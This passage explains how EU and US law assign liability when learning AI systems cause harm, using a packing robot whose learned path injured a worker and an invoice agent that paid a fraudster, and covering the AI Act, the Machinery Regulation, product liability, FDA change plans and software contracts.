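| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027), and new AI requirements for machinery |

High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date are covered by these rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Nightly training may greatly change what an agent does without changing its design in the ordinary sense, so a provider could argue that an old agent remains exempt however much it learns.

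The Omnibus also helps a deployer that becomes a provider by requiring the original provider to supply technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that wanted to rate its clerks with the invoice agent should therefore first check whether the vendor's terms forbid it.

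Providers and deployers of AI systems, including agents that don't keep learning, must support AI literacy among the people who operate those systems for them. The Omnibus weakened this duty, and no company has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. An obvious first step would be to tell the clerk that approvals teach the agent.

### Learning machines and fixed limits

The Omnibus also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. Robots instead come under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The Commission must add AI requirements to it by August 2028, and these must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, logs and human oversight. Those rules don't include the AI Act's separate duties for deployers, so the factory's duties would come mainly from workplace safety law.

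Under the Machinery Regulation, an outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A robot that learns to place housings wouldn't need this assessment if a fixed scanner stopped it near people. It's less clear whether the requirement applies to the factory in Pohang, where a neural network estimated how close people were. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it may not cover a network that engineers trained once and then froze.

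The control system requirements matter more for the packer. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. It must also prevent the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. The robot could therefore learn any path on its side of a fixed boundary, but the manufacturer should have made sure that eleven corrections could not move that boundary.

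Manufacturers also have to design machines so that operators don't need to concentrate on monitoring for long periods. Many of the takeover experiments depended on that kind of monitoring.

The machine must keep data on safety-related decisions for one year, and records of interventions and safety-software versions for five years. An injured person may have up to ten years from the product's release to start a claim, so some of this evidence could be gone by then. The regulation also reserves these records for showing the authorities that a machine complies, so courts may have to decide whether an injured worker can use them too.

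All three EU laws use the term "substantial modification", but they define it differently:

| Law | What the change must do, besides being unforeseen | Who becomes responsible |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Affect compliance with the act or alter the intended purpose | The person who makes it becomes the provider |
| Machinery Regulation | Create a hazard or increase a risk, so that the machine needs certain new protective measures | The person who makes it becomes the manufacturer, unless it is a private user's own machine |
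| Product Liability Directive | Meet the threshold in safety law. If there isn't one, alter the product's performance, purpose or type and also its hazards | The person who makes it outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies the product or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer |

For machinery, the new measures must be guards or devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures that keep the machine stable or strong. The robot's wider path increased a risk, but the factory could correct it by restoring the old path, and the manufacturer had planned for the robot to learn. So the factory would probably not become the manufacturer just by correcting the robot, although it might if it removed the boundary to let the arm reach further.

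### How American law differs

The United States has no general law on AI liability, and state law governs most injuries. A person who claims negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In 1947, the judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. This resembles the earlier rule for when the clerk should check an invoice. Suppose that testing each new version of the robot's policy costs $500, and that without the test one version in 1,000 would cause an $800,000 injury. P × L is $800, so skipping the test would be negligent. Courts treat the formula as a guide and also consider safety standards and what similar companies do.

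Product liability in most states covers defects in manufacture or design and inadequate warnings. The product must usually have been defective when it left the seller, which seems to help a manufacturer whose robot learned its bad habit later. But the packer could argue that the original design was defective because it let corrections move the arm into an aisle. Many states would require the packer to identify a reasonable alternative design, and a fixed boundary on the arm's movement would be a good candidate. The manufacturer might reply that the factory had altered the product, but this defence is weaker if the change was foreseeable, and the seller of a robot that learns from corrections should expect people to correct it.

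The law is less settled on whether software by itself is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims about the design of Character.AI's chatbot go ahead, but other courts may disagree. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their own conduct was not a cause.

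### The FDA's advance plans for medical AI

American law's clearest rules on planned learning are for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application each time.

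Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan has three parts. For software that looks for tumours in X-rays and learns from radiologists' corrections, they might look like this:

1. A description of the changes, such as retraining every three months on corrected images from the same types of scanner.
2. A protocol for making and testing them. The new version might have to find at least 94% of tumours in a separate set of images, without raising false alarms above 8%, or the old version stays in use.
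3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another.

The plan can cover automatic updates and versions that differ from one hospital to another. It can't cover a change outside the device's intended use, such as moving from tumours to broken bones. The AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes, but the FDA has described in more detail what a plan should contain. An invoice agent needs no such approval, though its owner could use the same kind of plan.

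### Who would pay for the packer's injury

The packer's first payment would probably come from accident insurance. In most American states, workers' compensation covers medical costs and part of the lost wages without proof of fault. In return, the packer usually can't sue the employer or the colleague for negligence. Germany has a similar arrangement, with exceptions such as intentional harm. Other European countries protect employers from claims to varying degrees.

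The operator would therefore be unlikely to pay anything. Outside such insurance schemes, employers are generally liable to people injured by their employees' negligence at work. This rule doesn't cover AI agents, because they aren't employees. A claimant who relies on it has to show that a person was negligent or that the company itself failed to take care, for example by letting the robot train without a test.

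The packer could then claim from the manufacturer for losses that the insurance didn't cover, and the insurer could usually recover its own payments. In the EU, for a robot released after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, the packer's best argument would run as follows:

1. The log shows that the arm left its defined movement space.
2. This broke a mandatory safety requirement, so the court presumes a defect.
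3. A moving arm in an aisle typically causes this kind of injury, so the court also presumes the link between the defect and the injury.
4. The manufacturer had supplied the training tool and could send updates, so it can't rely on the defect having arisen later.

The fourth step is the least certain. The third would also fail if the manufacturer showed, for example, that a falling housing, not the arm, had hurt the packer.

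The two systems can produce very different payments. Suppose the packer's remaining losses are $200,000, and a court considers the factory 60% at fault for having no barrier and the manufacturer 40%. Under the Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer owes the packer the full $200,000, and whether it can recover anything from the factory depends on national law. Some American states let a jury assign fault to an employer that the worker can't sue, and make each defendant pay only its own share. In those states, the manufacturer would owe $80,000, and the packer couldn't recover the other $120,000 from anyone.

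### Who would pay for the false invoice

The accounts department's loss is only money, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover it. American product liability doesn't normally do so either, because of a rule that leaves purely financial losses from a product to contract law. The company would have these possible claims:

| Claim against | What the company must show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
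| The fraudster | Who received the money | The money has usually gone |
| The real supplier | That its carelessness made the fraud possible | The supplier may have done nothing wrong |
| The bank | That the bank broke one of its own duties | The company's agent authorised the payment |
| The software vendor | A breach of contract that caused the loss | Limits on liability, and the clerk's approvals |
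| The clerk | Serious fault | The clerk was careful |

The company still owes the real supplier $4,200, because paying the wrong person doesn't normally settle a debt, so at first it would have to pay twice. It might avoid the second payment if the supplier's poor security had let the fraudster into its email. In 2018, an American appeals court considered a car dealer that had sent more than $700,000 to a hacker posing as the seller, another dealer. The court held that who bore the loss should depend on which dealer had failed to take reasonable care, and that the loss could be divided between them.

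The bank is also unlikely to pay. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to warn a payer if the name and account number on a transfer don't match, although businesses that send payments in batches can opt out. If the bank gave the warning and the agent ignored it, the company would bear the loss.

That leaves the vendor, whose contract with the company decides most of the dispute. The company would argue that the vendor promised reliable payment controls but supplied software that turned approvals into a rule without recording the phone calls. The vendor would point to the clerk's approvals and to any clause that makes the customer responsible for its own feedback. A court would have to decide whether such a clause applies when the feedback was correct but the software drew the wrong conclusion from it. A clause making the customer "responsible for the accuracy of feedback" would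 help the company, because its approvals were accurate.

Even a successful claim might not recover the whole loss. Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to the fees for the previous twelve months. If the agent costs $200 a month, the limit is $2,400, and the company would still lose at least $1,800.

A better contract would settle these matters before the agent starts work. It could require the vendor to show each new rule to a named person, keep the history of rules and feedback for several years, and test changes to payment controls. It could also set a higher limit on the vendor's liability for payments the agent makes under a rule nobody approved. A large customer may be able to negotiate these, but a small accounts department will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

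The company would be unlikely to recover the money from the clerk. German labour courts, for instance, generally don't make employees pay for slight negligence and make them pay only part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and the clerk wasn't negligent at all. Insurance against fraud might cover the payment, but some policies apply only when a criminal deceives an employee, and the insurer could argue that the criminal had deceived only the agent.
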